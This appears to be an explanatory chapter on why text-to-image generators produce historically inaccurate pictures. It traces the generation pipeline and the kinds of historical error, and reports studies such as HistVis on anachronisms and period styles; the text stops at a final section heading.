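# Controlling historically inaccurate and inappropriate outputs in text-to-image generation models

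## From a text request to a finished image

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the results were historically inaccurate or offensive, as Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Such pictures are made by a text-to-image model, a system that produces a picture from a written request called a prompt. These systems have since become everyday tools. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that by November 2026 people were creating 4 billion images a week with the products of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

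When a user requests "a doctor in 1850", more than one program is usually involved in producing the picture. A language model, which generates text, may first rewrite the request. A text encoder then turns the wording into numbers, which the generator uses to produce a picture. Other models check the request and the picture against the company's rules, and the app displays whatever passes. If the doctor's coat is wrong for the period, either the rewriting or the generator may have caused the error, and each requires a different fix.

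### Training on captioned pictures

A generator learns from a very large collection of images, each paired with a text about it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until a given text leads to images like those that accompanied similar texts in the collection. The results therefore depend heavily on the captions, and web captions are poor. According to *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues on OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3, these captions commonly leave out background objects, the number and position of things, colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. In a scene from 1850, those details are most of the evidence of the period.

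Some captions are wrong. Many captions come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image, which can be an advertisement or a joke. In one example from the paper, the alt text for a modern white bathtub advertises a shop called Victorian Plumbing. Training on that pair exposes the model to the word "victorian" alongside a modern tub.

Betker and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model to write long, detailed captions, then training DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. This made DALL-E 3 follow prompts better, but it also worked best with long descriptions, which users rarely type.

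### Rewriting and encoding the request

To close that gap, they had GPT-4, a language model, expand each short request into a detailed one before it reached the generator, a step called prompt rewriting. The user's text is the original prompt, and the expanded text is the rewritten prompt. A separate generator, such as DALL-E 3, receives only the rewritten prompt.

Prompt expansion adds details that the user did not specify. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reproduces an expansion of "a cab driver" that puts an experienced driver in a vintage taxi in the midday sun and mentions "his weathered face" and worn leather jacket. The original prompt gave neither the driver's sex nor the age of the car. An expansion of "a doctor in 1850" might add a frock coat and an oil lamp, or an anachronistic electric lamp. The expanded prompt therefore sets part of the image's historical content before the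 model generates the image.

The text encoder, itself a neural network, converts the rewritten prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The date in the prompt, 1850, affects the picture only through associations that the encoder and the generator learned in training. The encoder does not look up what a surgery looked like in that year.

### From noise to picture

Most of the published research on image generators concerns diffusion models, which Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, describe as learning to reverse a gradual addition of noise. In training, a program compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

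$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the image survives at stage $t$. The network receives the mixture, the stage and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the array, guided by the encoded prompt, and the program removes some of it. After the last step, a decoder turns the array into a full-size picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator that Yamamoto and colleagues studied, took 28 steps.

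They also asked when the details that the prompt leaves out are determined. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21. For the prompt "capital letter a", a question might be what colour the letter would be. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as later. Answers about clothing, hair, colours and the exact identity of objects improved a good deal at later steps. A wrong answer at step 6 does not prove that the coat was still undetermined, since the language model may have failed to detect it. Still, the results fit a process in which the doctor's room takes shape early, and the garments and instruments, which indicate the scene's period, come later.

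Newer designs keep this outline. According to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), the dominant design combines transformers, the type of network behind language models, with "flow-based" training, in which the network learns a path from noise to image.

### Generation inside a multimodal model

With DALL-E 3, a chatbot wrote the prompt and a separate diffusion model made the picture. A multimodal model combines the two. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as a single neural network that processes text, sound and images as both input and output. OpenAI released the image feature in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the feature as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. The model can therefore draw directly on what it has learned from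 text about nineteenth-century medicine when it makes a picture, without relying on a rewritten prompt.

OpenAI did not publish the details of how GPT-4o generates images. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported that the best outside guess was that the model generates a rough image in patches and passes it to a diffusion model for finishing. The newsletter also saw a practical benefit in having one model in control, because with a separate prompt rewriter and image generator, it had been hard to tell why a system put an elephant in a picture when the user had asked for none.

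Even less is publicly known about the current systems. OpenAI declined to specify whether Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. The same article gives 12 May 2026 as the retirement date of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's best-documented generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request and searches the web before generating, to turn a basic prompt into a researched picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro does much the same, according to The Decoder, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. For "a doctor in 1850", this step matters more than the choice between diffusion and autoregression, because a search can bring in facts about the period that the model never learned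 or does not reliably apply.

### Checks and display

Companies add checks before and after the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three. A language model screens the request before it reaches the generator. A second model, which handles both text and images, inspects everything that goes into the generator, including any photographs the user uploaded. The same model then inspects the finished image and can stop the app from showing it. This last kind of check is called an output filter.

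These checks enforce a content policy. The card reports test results for sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing and a remaining category that includes religious figures. A picture of an 1850 doctor in the wrong coat fits none of these categories, so it can pass every check and still be historically inaccurate.

Images that pass carry provenance data, a record that AI made them. OpenAI uses both C2PA, an industry metadata format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

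### One prompt, many possible pictures

Generation starts from random noise, and different noise leads to a different picture. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over images, with some kinds of picture likely and others rare. One picture, or even a screen of four, is too small a sample to reveal much about that distribution.

Suppose that a model answers "a doctor in 1850" with an elderly bearded man 80% of the time, and that the app shows four pictures, each from fresh noise. The chance that all four show the bearded man is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The chance of exactly three is also about 41%. So roughly four users in five see a set with at most one exception, and only 15% see an even split. A user who gets four bearded men cannot tell whether the model favours them 80% of the time or always. (The arithmetic assumes independent pictures. It fails for features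 such as the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which can make up to eight images together and keep the characters consistent across them.)

Real models can be more lopsided for individual prompts than their averages suggest. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation on prompts for single people, such as "a doctor", with 20 pictures for each prompt. Men made up 79% of the results. If every prompt had given men 79% of the time, about 99% of the prompts would have produced both men and women in 20 tries. Only 46% did. For the rest, all 20 pictures showed the same gender.

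Several features of current models narrow the distribution further. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little variation when they sampled repeatedly from one prompt in two fast generators. Speed is part of the reason, since models built to finish in a few steps can give very similar images from different starting noise (*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, 2026). *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows that tuning a model towards pictures people rate highly can also lead it to produce nearly identical characters. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that longer prompts produce less varied pictures than short ones. This matters for prompt rewriting, because an expanded prompt that describes one particular doctor leaves the generator less room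 to produce any other.

### Underspecified prompts and defaults

A sentence can mention a doctor without specifying the doctor's face, age, sex or clothing, but a picture of the doctor usually has to show them. A prompt is underspecified if it leaves out something the picture must show, as nearly every short prompt does. A model's default is what it tends to show when the prompt leaves a detail out.

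*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "a doctor", which may consistently produce a man in a white coat. This is a narrow but possible picture of a doctor today. If the prompt is "a doctor in 1850", the coat is an anachronism, because physicians began wearing white coats only late in the nineteenth century. The date should change the clothing in the image, but whether it does depends on how strongly training has tied the coat to the word "doctor".

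Defaults differ between products and can change with a single word in the prompt. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from four neutral prompts and sorted them with a face classifier, software that labels faces by apparent race and gender. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. The classifier labeled about 96% of the people in each model's pictures as white. With GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women.

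Defaults also do not reliably become more balanced as models improve. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran gender-neutral prompts for 20 occupations through four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70% in version 3 Medium. Some defaults concern traits few users would think to mention. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) did not ask for attractive people, but human raters found the faces from all 23 generators they compared more attractive than photographs of real people.

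For each stage, the table shows what happens to the request "a doctor in 1850", how errors can enter, and what a developer can do.

| Stage | How an error can enter | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Captions omit or misstate the period; one kind of doctor dominates the images | Select the images, improve the captions, tune the model afterwards |
| Rewriting or reasoning | The language model adds a wrong object, or a trait that the user did not request | Change its instructions; look up facts or reference pictures and supply them |
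| Encoding and generation | A modern default outweighs "1850" | Steer the generation towards or away from particular content |
| Check on the request | The check stops a harmless request | Adjust the rules for refusal |
| Check on the finished image | The filter tests for policy violations and lets a historical error through | Compare the picture with the request, then block it or generate again |
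| Display | A viewer takes the picture for a record of the period | Add a visible label and provenance data |

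## What makes a picture of the past accurate

A picture of the past is accurate to the extent that it agrees with the evidence about its subject. The subject may be a person, a crowd, a street or an event, and each requires different evidence. A picture of a doctor in 1850 could show a believable face but the wrong coat. Historical errors fall into five kinds, and fixing one may leave the others.

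### Five kinds of error

The narrowest kind of accuracy concerns the attributes of a named person. George Washington was a tall white man who powdered his own hair and wore no wig, and several artists recorded his face from life. A picture that gives him a full beard or changes his race contradicts that record.

A picture can also misstate the make-up of a group. The 55 delegates who attended the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 were all white men. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) reproduce a picture of the Founding Fathers in which DALL-E 3 got the group's make-up wrong after they added a request for diversity to the prompt. They use "demographic factuality" to mean that the races and genders in a picture match those of the people who took part in the event.

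Errors in objects, dress and practices include anachronisms, which are things shown in a period when they did not exist. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, generated 400 pictures of Neanderthal life with DALL-E 3 and found thatched dwellings, ladders, glass vessels and metal tools, all tens of thousands of years too early. The bodies, in contrast, looked too primitive. Most were stooped and hairy, with brows and jaws too extreme for any known Neanderthal, and they matched early twentieth-century drawings better than current science.

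A picture can get an event wrong even when every object in it fits the time and place. Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, prompted DALL-E 2 with "Tank Man, 1989", which refers to the photograph of a lone civilian blocking a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. The model produced an image of a soldier looking proudly at a tank. Soldiers and tanks were both in Beijing that June, but the image leaves out the civilian and his act of defiance.

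The last kind concerns the look of the medium. No photograph of a scene from 1790 survives, because the oldest surviving photograph from a camera dates from the 1820s. A photographic look counts as an error if the picture is presented as a record from the time, but not if it is presented as a modern depiction, like a film set in 1790. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025), which measured the period styles of three generators, likewise treats such styles as a source of stereotypes rather than as factual errors.

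### Offert's argument about periods and their media

Offert, a media theorist, thinks the look of the medium matters more than this suggests. He asked what idea of the past one can infer from a model's outputs, and began with CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that DALL-E 2 depends on. CLIP places pictures and texts in a shared numerical space, with related items close together.

He first used a CLIP-based search engine to look for "images of the Holocaust" in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The results, all black and white, included US Army photographs directly linked to the subject. They also included volcanic lava from 1980 and several pairs of shoes from 1995, which have no direct link to it but resemble the imagery of Holocaust remembrance. CLIP had evidently learned this visual language, including its metaphors.

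The museum search is weak evidence by itself, since so much art photography is black and white. Offert's work with generators is stronger evidence. When he had DALL-E 2 make a colour photograph of a fascist parade in 1935, the picture had the subdued palette and vivid reds of early Kodachrome, a colour film his prompt had not mentioned. Kodak did not sell Kodachrome for still cameras until 1936, a year after the parade's supposed date. With both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, he found it difficult or impossible to get a colour photograph of such a parade without some historical film look unless he added many keywords.

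Offert concludes that these models tie a period to the media that recorded it, so the recent past comes out in black and white and the distant past as marble. They can easily produce new content, such as an astronaut on a horse, but struggle to show familiar content in an unfamiliar form, such as 1935 in the ordinary daylight colour an eyewitness saw. He draws the political conclusion that if fascism can appear only in the look of old film, the pictures make it seem safely over.

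Prompts that refer to one particular image or event fail differently. "Laocoön and His Sons, between 27 BC and 68 AD" refers to an ancient sculpture of a priest and his sons in agony as serpents kill them, but DALL-E 2 produced a serene Black family. Offert attributes the family's race to a superficial attempt by OpenAI to reduce bias. The missing agony, Offert argues, comes from a more basic property of the model, which has to return some picture whether or not it can connect the words to the event.

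His evidence is a handful of prompts to models from 2021 and 2022. Current systems that search the web before generating an image may well find the right photograph of Tank Man. The link between period and medium is better supported, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić later measured it in 30,000 pictures from newer generators.

### Realism, faithfulness, plausibility and representation

Photorealism, or how closely a picture resembles a photograph, has little to do with whether its content is accurate. Architecture shows this clearly because its styles have written rules. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, collected 600 pictures from five popular generators in January 2025, and two architectural historians marked each one as accurate or inaccurate for the style or feature in the prompt. On average, 42% were accurate. The historians marked 95% of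 the pictures of Corinthian capitals, the leafy tops of the most ornate classical columns, as accurate, but only 5% of those of the plainer Doric and Ionic capitals. The generators tended to add ornament everywhere, which is right for Corinthian capitals but makes Doric ones inaccurate.

A viewer without that training can judge a picture's accuracy by little more than how familiar it looks. The media researcher Roland Meyer told DW's *Fact check* (2026) that generated pictures of the past look convincing because they match our expectations.

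Faithfulness to the prompt is also separate from historical accuracy. A user who types "a Neanderthal checking a smartphone" wants an anachronism, and a faithful picture contains one. Evaluation tools can fail to separate the two. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a test for image generators, includes a grading question on whether a picture accurately reflects the "iconic elements" of a historical period. Some iconic elements, such as the Vikings' horned helmets discussed later, never existed.

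A picture is historically plausible if it fits what is known of its period, in cases where no record settles the exact scene. Most generated pictures of the past can be no more than plausible, since nobody recorded what a given anonymous doctor looked like on a given day. Plausibility is hard to judge, even for experts. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a study of text, two experts tried to tell genuine Victorian passages from generated ones. One caught every generated passage, often because the prose was a little too clear. But both experts mistook 40–50% of the genuine passages for generated ones, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Pictures may be easier to judge than prose, but these results show that real evidence from a period can seem wrong to a specialist.

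Fair representation usually concerns a whole set of pictures. Archaeologists faced problems of representation long before image generators existed. Stuff (2025) recounts Diane Gifford-Gonzalez's review of 231 depictions of prehistoric men, none of whom was touching a child, a woman or an older person. Any single picture of a man making a tool is plausible, but together the 231 pictures suggest a society in which men never held their children.

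### Five hard cases

It is easy to judge whether a picture of George Washington gets his race and sex right, but harder to judge his face. The earliest known portrait of him from life dates from 1772, when he was 40, so a picture of him at 20 is partly a guess, and a critic could fault the face only for features that later portraits rule out.

Pictures of German soldiers in 1943 are harder to judge, because most of the soldiers were white but some were not. Germany had formed an Indian Legion of roughly 3,000 men, mostly prisoners of war from the British Indian Army. They wore German uniform with a leaping tiger on the sleeve badge, and Sikhs among them kept their turbans. Germany also formed larger units from Soviet prisoners of Central Asian origin. A picture of a Sikh in German uniform on the French Atlantic coast in late 1943 can therefore be accurate in every detail, but it is a poor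 answer to a request for a typical German soldier. The legion's existence also does not justify the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Gemini produced in 2024, since a user who asks for a German soldier has not asked for a member of a rare unit, and an accurate picture of one would need that unit's dress and setting.

No census of Roman London survives. Chemical traces in teeth from the town's cemeteries show that some residents grew up around the Mediterranean, but they do not reveal skin colour. A picture of a street crowd could plausibly include several dark-skinned people or none, and the evidence does not fix a proportion. Objects can be easier to judge. A stall selling tomatoes is wrong because the plant reached Europe from the Americas in the sixteenth century.

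The popular image of Vikings in horned helmets contradicts the evidence. According to the National Museum of Denmark's *Viking helmets*, only one preserved helmet is known from the Viking Age, and it has no horns. It comes from a warrior's grave at Gjermundbu in Norway, and Science Norway gives its likely date as 950 to 975. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Horned Helmets Falsely Attributed to Vikings* reports that a famous pair of horned helmets from Viksø, Denmark, dates to about 900 BCE, nearly 2,000 years before the Vikings. Atlas Obscura traces the popular image largely to nineteenth-century costume designs for Wagner's *Ring* operas.

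One hornless helmet cannot prove that no Viking wore horns. The museum points out that helmets are rare finds partly because people did not usually bury them with the dead. Horns are therefore a weaker kind of error than tomatoes in Roman London, which were impossible. But no evidence supports horns, and that is enough to call them inaccurate in a picture presented as showing Viking dress. If the user asked for horns, the generator followed the prompt and the inaccuracy came from the request.

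*Hamilton*, the 2015 musical about the American founders, cast mostly Black, Latino and Asian American actors, and the Black actor Christopher Jackson played Washington in the original Broadway production. Audiences did not take this as a claim about Washington's race. If a user asks for a poster with similar casting, the model should depict Washington in a way that would be an error in a textbook illustration. The two pictures could be identical, so checking the image alone cannot show whether it is an error.

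### The baseline problem

To call the make-up of a group wrong, a critic needs a baseline, meaning the proportions that the pictures should show. Even with a perfect baseline, no single picture can match a distribution, because a picture of one soldier shows a man who either belonged to the Indian Legion or did not. Suppose that one German soldier in 1,000 served in the legion, which is a generous estimate. A generator that reproduced this share exactly would include a legionary in about 0.4% of four-picture screens, and about 90% of batches of 100 pictures would contain none. A test of demographic accuracy for such a prompt therefore needs thousands of pictures. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer told DW that each visualisation of a scene excludes other, equally possible interpretations.

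Good baselines are also scarce, because records disproportionately cover wealthy and literate people and recent periods. In DIZH's *Synthetic archives* (2025), a page from a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, Meyer describes the billions of images and texts behind generative AI as full of gaps and dominated by Western, commercial imagery. Copyright skews the digital record further. When Magnani and Clindaniel collected scholarship on Neanderthals, most of the 378 full articles they could download dated from 1927 or earlier, because older work has passed into the public domain. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić judged that they could not reliably establish a factual baseline for prompts that name only an activity and a period.

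Racial categories add a problem that better archives would not solve. Both they and Wan and colleagues used FairFace, a face classifier that sorts people into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. "Latino" has no meaning before the European conquest of the Americas, and a Roman merchant from Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, does not clearly fit any of the seven. Romans cared a great deal about whether someone was a citizen, a freed slave or a slave, and no classifier can read that from a face. The categories work tolerably for some modern events, which is one reason the Founding Fathers are a clearer test than Roman London.

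### Four standards of comparison

Original documents and objects are the strongest standard for judging pictures of named people and well-recorded events. A portrait made from life can establish the shape of a person's nose, and the Gjermundbu helmet can establish what one Viking helmet looked like. They are weaker evidence of what was typical, because which objects survive is a matter of luck. A generated picture is not evidence of the past, however closely it matches these sources. The historian Mary D. Lewis, writing for the American Historical Association (2026), argues that AI cannot produce historical images, "only simulations thereof".

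Experts can assess more, because they can weigh a whole scene against many sources. Their judgement works best with explicit criteria, such as the list that Magrill and colleagues' two historians used for borderline cases. The historians then resolved their disagreements by discussion. The standard for accuracy also changes as scholarship does. When Magnani and Clindaniel compared their pictures numerically with 2,063 abstracts of Neanderthal research, the closest matches came on average from the late 1980s and early 1990s. This comparison measures similarity of theme and cannot detect errors such as a misplaced ladder. But a picture can match the best research of 1990 and still conflict with current research, so a claim that it is accurate needs to specify the date of the research used to judge it.

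Encyclopedia text is easy to obtain and covers thousands of events. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the race and gender of participants from Wikipedia passages, and two annotators who checked a sample found about 93% of the labels correct. Despite the errors, such labels are a usable reference for checking images of famous events. Encyclopedias rarely describe what anonymous people wore or how they stood, so they are less useful for checking dress or the course of a minor event.

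The weakest standard is a language model's own estimate. It is always available, even for seventeenth-century cooks, for whom no statistics exist, but it may come from the same stereotypes as the picture. Models are also better at some historical questions than others. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on photographs of Indian artefacts. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 92% at identifying materials that were unavailable when an object was made, but it put four objects in the right chronological order only 37% of the time, against 4% for random guessing.

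Models can also recognise an anachronistic object without judging the scene to be inaccurate. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted objects from after 1930 into 1,600 older photographs and asked 18 vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, whether each scene fitted its stated country and period. GPT-4o recognised the inserted object in most of the altered photographs but still accepted about a quarter of those scenes as consistent. Two Gemini 2.5 models accepted fewer than 9%. The 18 models recognised traffic cones easily but objected to only a fifth of the scenes in which they had recognised one, perhaps because cones look too ordinary to be associated with a particular period.

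Human evaluators did better than the models overall, but their accuracy varied by country. They accepted the original photograph and rejected the altered version 98% of the time for photographs of China and 68% of the time for those of the Netherlands.

### What a critic must know about the prompt

Before calling an output inaccurate, a critic needs answers to five questions.

1. Did the user want a depiction of the past, or a recasting, a joke or a fantasy?
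2. Is the subject a named person, a particular event or group, or only a type, such as "a Viking"?
3. Which place and date does the request fix, and how precisely?
4. Does the evidence rule out the feature in dispute, merely fail to support it, or leave it open?
5. Does the complaint concern one picture or the pattern across many?

Judging a picture's accuracy also requires knowing how it will be used, because its presentation can introduce an error that is not in the image itself. *Principle 4* of the London Charter, a set of guidelines for computer visualisations of cultural heritage, requires makers to tell users whether an image shows an existing state, a restoration from evidence or a hypothesis, and how uncertain it is. Archaeologists at Pompeii followed that practice when they used AI to reconstruct the appearance of a victim of the eruption of 79 AD and, according to DW, presented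 the result as a scientific reconstruction. It would have been false to caption the same image as a photograph.

The prompt "a doctor in 1850" names no person or country, so a physician in Canton or Calcutta fits it as well as one in London. If the user wants a realistic depiction, a modern white coat would be inaccurate in any of those cities. The doctor could accurately be a woman, since Elizabeth Blackwell had earned her medical degree in New York State in 1849, or a Black man, since James McCune Smith was practising in New York City. If 20 pictures in a row showed women, each could depict a possible doctor of 1850, but the set would badly misrepresent the profession.

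## Anachronisms, period styles and default faces learned from training images

Image generators make historical mistakes even when no chatbot rewrites the user's prompt and no developer adds instructions about whom to show. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić sent short prompts directly to three open models, and the resulting pictures included headphones in the eighteenth century, a vacuum cleaner in the nineteenth, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. These mistakes therefore come from the models themselves, and most likely from the pictures and captions they were trained on.

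### What the training pictures contain

Photography did not exist in 1750, so a model can learn what a kitchen looked like then only from paintings and prints of the time, later artists' depictions, or modern photographs of restored houses and people in costume.

Even for periods with photography, some countries have far fewer available photographs than others. Park and colleagues gathered 8,456 photographs from between 1870 and 1929 to build their test, AnachroBench. Their only source for Germany, China and Japan was Wikimedia Commons, which supplied 3,677 German photographs, 153 Chinese and 121 Japanese, although the search covered ten more years for the two Asian countries and China had about seven times Germany's population. These counts come from one team's search and do not describe any generator's training set. But generators learn from the same open web, and a model trained on many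 images of German streets from 1900 and few of Chinese ones will have little basis for depicting Canton in that period.

Many old photographs also contain few clues to their date. A model learns almost nothing about 1905 from a photograph captioned "1905" that shows only a field and a fence. When Park and colleagues discarded violent or offensive pictures and those without clear clues to their period, only 41% remained. Developers who filter training images for safety also remove some historical pictures.

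Objects also survive unevenly. Ranjan and colleagues selected 1,600 artefacts from about 220,000 in an online collection of Indian museums. In their selection, terracotta dominates the prehistoric periods, and manuscripts become prominent only in later ones. Because cloth, wood and leather mostly rot, pictures of museum objects provide far more evidence of a period's pottery than of its clothing.

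Captions can also teach a model the wrong things about a period. The date in a caption is often the date of the picture itself, as in "engraving, 1650". From such captions, a model could learn to associate the seventeenth century with the look of engravings before it learns what people then wore or used. Other captions describe a modern picture as if it came from the past. A photograph of a re-enactor may be captioned only "Roman soldier", and a film still only "London, 1888". A model trained on those pairs would link the period to modern fabrics, haircuts and lighting.

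Words for activities probably make generated images look more modern, because people upload far more pictures of today than of any earlier time. Most photographs with a caption like "woman listening to music" are recent, and many show headphones. If the prompt adds "in the 18th century", that phrase has to outweigh the modern details the model has learned to associate with the activity.

### The HistVis test

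De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić built a collection of pictures called HistVis that makes it possible to observe this contest between activity and date. Every prompt follows the pattern "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They wrote 100 activities in 20 categories, such as cooking, farming, praying and travelling, all of which people have done in some form for centuries. They combined each with ten periods: the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Three models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, then made ten pictures for each prompt:

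$$100 \times 10 \times 3 \times 10 = 30{,}000$$

Only the period changes between prompts for the same activity, so any differences between the pictures come from the date words or from chance. The prompts name no country, person, event or artistic style, so the models filled these in from their defaults.

### Each period in its own medium

To measure the default styles, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a classifier on 6,400 images from WikiArt, an online art collection. It sorts pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and it was right about nine times in ten on images it had not seen. They counted photographs with almost no colour as a separate style, monochrome. For each model $m$ and period $t$, they then calculated a Visual Style Dominance score:

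$$\mathrm{VSD}(m,t) = \max_s P_m(s \mid t)$$

$P_m(s \mid t)$ is the share of model $m$'s pictures for period $t$ that are in style $s$, and the score is the largest of these shares. For the seventeenth century, SDXL made engravings 93% of the time, so its score is 0.93. A model that used all six styles equally would score about 0.17.

They also tried to correct SDXL by asking for "a photorealistic image" and adding "black and white image" as a negative prompt, which is text describing what the model should avoid. The table gives SDXL's dominant style and its score before and after this change, along with the scores of the two other models. An asterisk means the leading style was too close to the next one to count as dominant.

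| Period | SDXL | SDXL after correction | SD3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | engraving 0.93 | engraving 0.83 | painting 0.86 | painting 0.88 |
| 18th century | engraving 0.89 | engraving 0.80 | painting 0.79 | painting 0.84 |
| 19th century | engraving 0.61 | engraving 0.51 | painting 0.64 | painting 0.58 |
| 1910s | monochrome 0.73 | painting 0.78 | monochrome 0.82 | monochrome 0.75 |
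| 1930s | monochrome 0.73 | painting 0.51 | monochrome 0.79 | monochrome 0.77 |
| 1950s | monochrome 0.66 | illustration 0.82 | monochrome 0.54 | monochrome 0.50* |
| 1970s | colour photo 0.33* | illustration 0.70 | colour photo 0.85 | colour photo 0.91 |
| 1990s | illustration 0.50 | illustration 0.56 | colour photo 0.96 | colour photo 0.95 |

Images from SD3 and FLUX.1 closely follow the history of picture-making, from paint to black-and-white film to colour film. FLUX.1's images of the 1950s vary between black-and-white and colour, and photographers were moving to colour in that decade. The prompts did not mention a medium, so the most plausible explanation for this sequence is the pictures that survive from each period. But this cannot be the whole cause, because SDXL and SD3 come from the same company and received the same prompts, yet SDXL shows the seventeenth century in engravings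 and SD3 shows it in paintings. The developer's choice of training images, or later tuning, must also play a part.

Asking SDXL for photorealism mostly failed to correct its period styles. It still depicted the seventeenth century in engravings 83% of the time. For the 1930s, the instruction removed much of the black and white, but the model switched to paintings instead of colour photographs. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried this only on SDXL, the oldest of the three models, and a model that follows instructions better might have complied.

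Colour photographs were the second most common style in pictures of the nineteenth century, making up about 31% of SD3's and 38% of FLUX.1's. Real colour photographs of daily life in that century hardly exist, because the first practical colour process went on sale only in 1907, so the look of these pictures probably came from later photographs, which could include costume dramas and re-enactments. The evidence is weak, since sepia prints may have had enough tint to count as colour.

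### Headphones in the eighteenth century

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked 30,000 pictures for anachronisms in two stages. First, GPT-4o read only the prompt, listed about nine things that might wrongly appear in the picture, and wrote a yes-or-no question about each. For a prompt about a person listening to music in the eighteenth century, its list included audio devices, and the question was whether the person was using any, such as headphones or smartphones. Then three vision-language models, GPT-4o and the smaller open models Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, looked at the picture and answered each question, with the majority deciding the result.

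Two measures summarise the results for an anachronistic element $z$:

$$\text{Frequency}(z) = \frac{\text{pictures in which the checkers found } z}{\text{all pictures}}$$

$$\text{Severity}(z) = \frac{\text{pictures in which the checkers found } z}{\text{cases in which GPT-4o had proposed } z}$$

"Severity" is a misleading name, because it measures how reliably an expected error appears, not how bad the error is. In SD3's seventeenth-century pictures, the checkers found modern clothing about three times as often as modern ironing equipment, yet clothing had a severity of 0.03 and ironing equipment a severity of 1.0. Clothing scored lower because GPT-4o had predicted it as an error for nearly every prompt and it seldom appeared, while the modern irons it predicted in only a few cases appeared every time.

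This contrast is the best evidence in HistVis that activity words can outweigh date words. The words "17th century" usually changed what a person wore, but they did not change the iron, because "ironing clothes" calls for a particular object that the model learned mainly in its modern form. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić draw the same conclusion from audio devices, which were also rare overall but likely to appear when the prompt mentioned music.

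SD3 produced the most anachronisms. The checkers flagged at least one in about 15% of its pictures of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, 20% for the nineteenth and 25% for the 1930s, but only 10% for the 1990s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12–13% across the centuries, and SDXL, the oldest model, stayed below 5%. SDXL's low rate may be because a model imitating old engravings also copies the objects in them, or because the checkers overlook small objects among engraved lines. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

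Some of the prompts encourage anachronisms. "A person communicating using a device" and "a person navigating using a device" could describe someone with a signal lamp or a sextant, but "device" is a modern word for a phone. Another prompt describes a person "closing a register after a sale", and the cash register dates from 1879. The rates measured with these prompts may therefore not match the rates for real users' requests.

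De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the automatic checkers with human judgment by showing 1,800 of SD3's pictures to crowdsourced participants, with three people assigned to each picture. The checkers' majority vote matched the human majority 75% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o alone, 68% for Llama and 63% for Qwen. However, only 2,040 of the 5,400 human answers passed the quality checks, enough for three answers each on at most 680 pictures, so the human majorities rest on fewer answers than planned.

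Agreement of 75% is also weak evidence of a checker's accuracy when most pictures contain no anachronism. If people found anachronisms in a fifth of the pictures, a checker that never flagged any would agree with them 80% of the time. The 25% figure for the 1930s could therefore be several points too high or too low. The large gap between SD3 and SDXL is more reliable because the same checkers examined both.

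### How far the evidence reaches back to the training data

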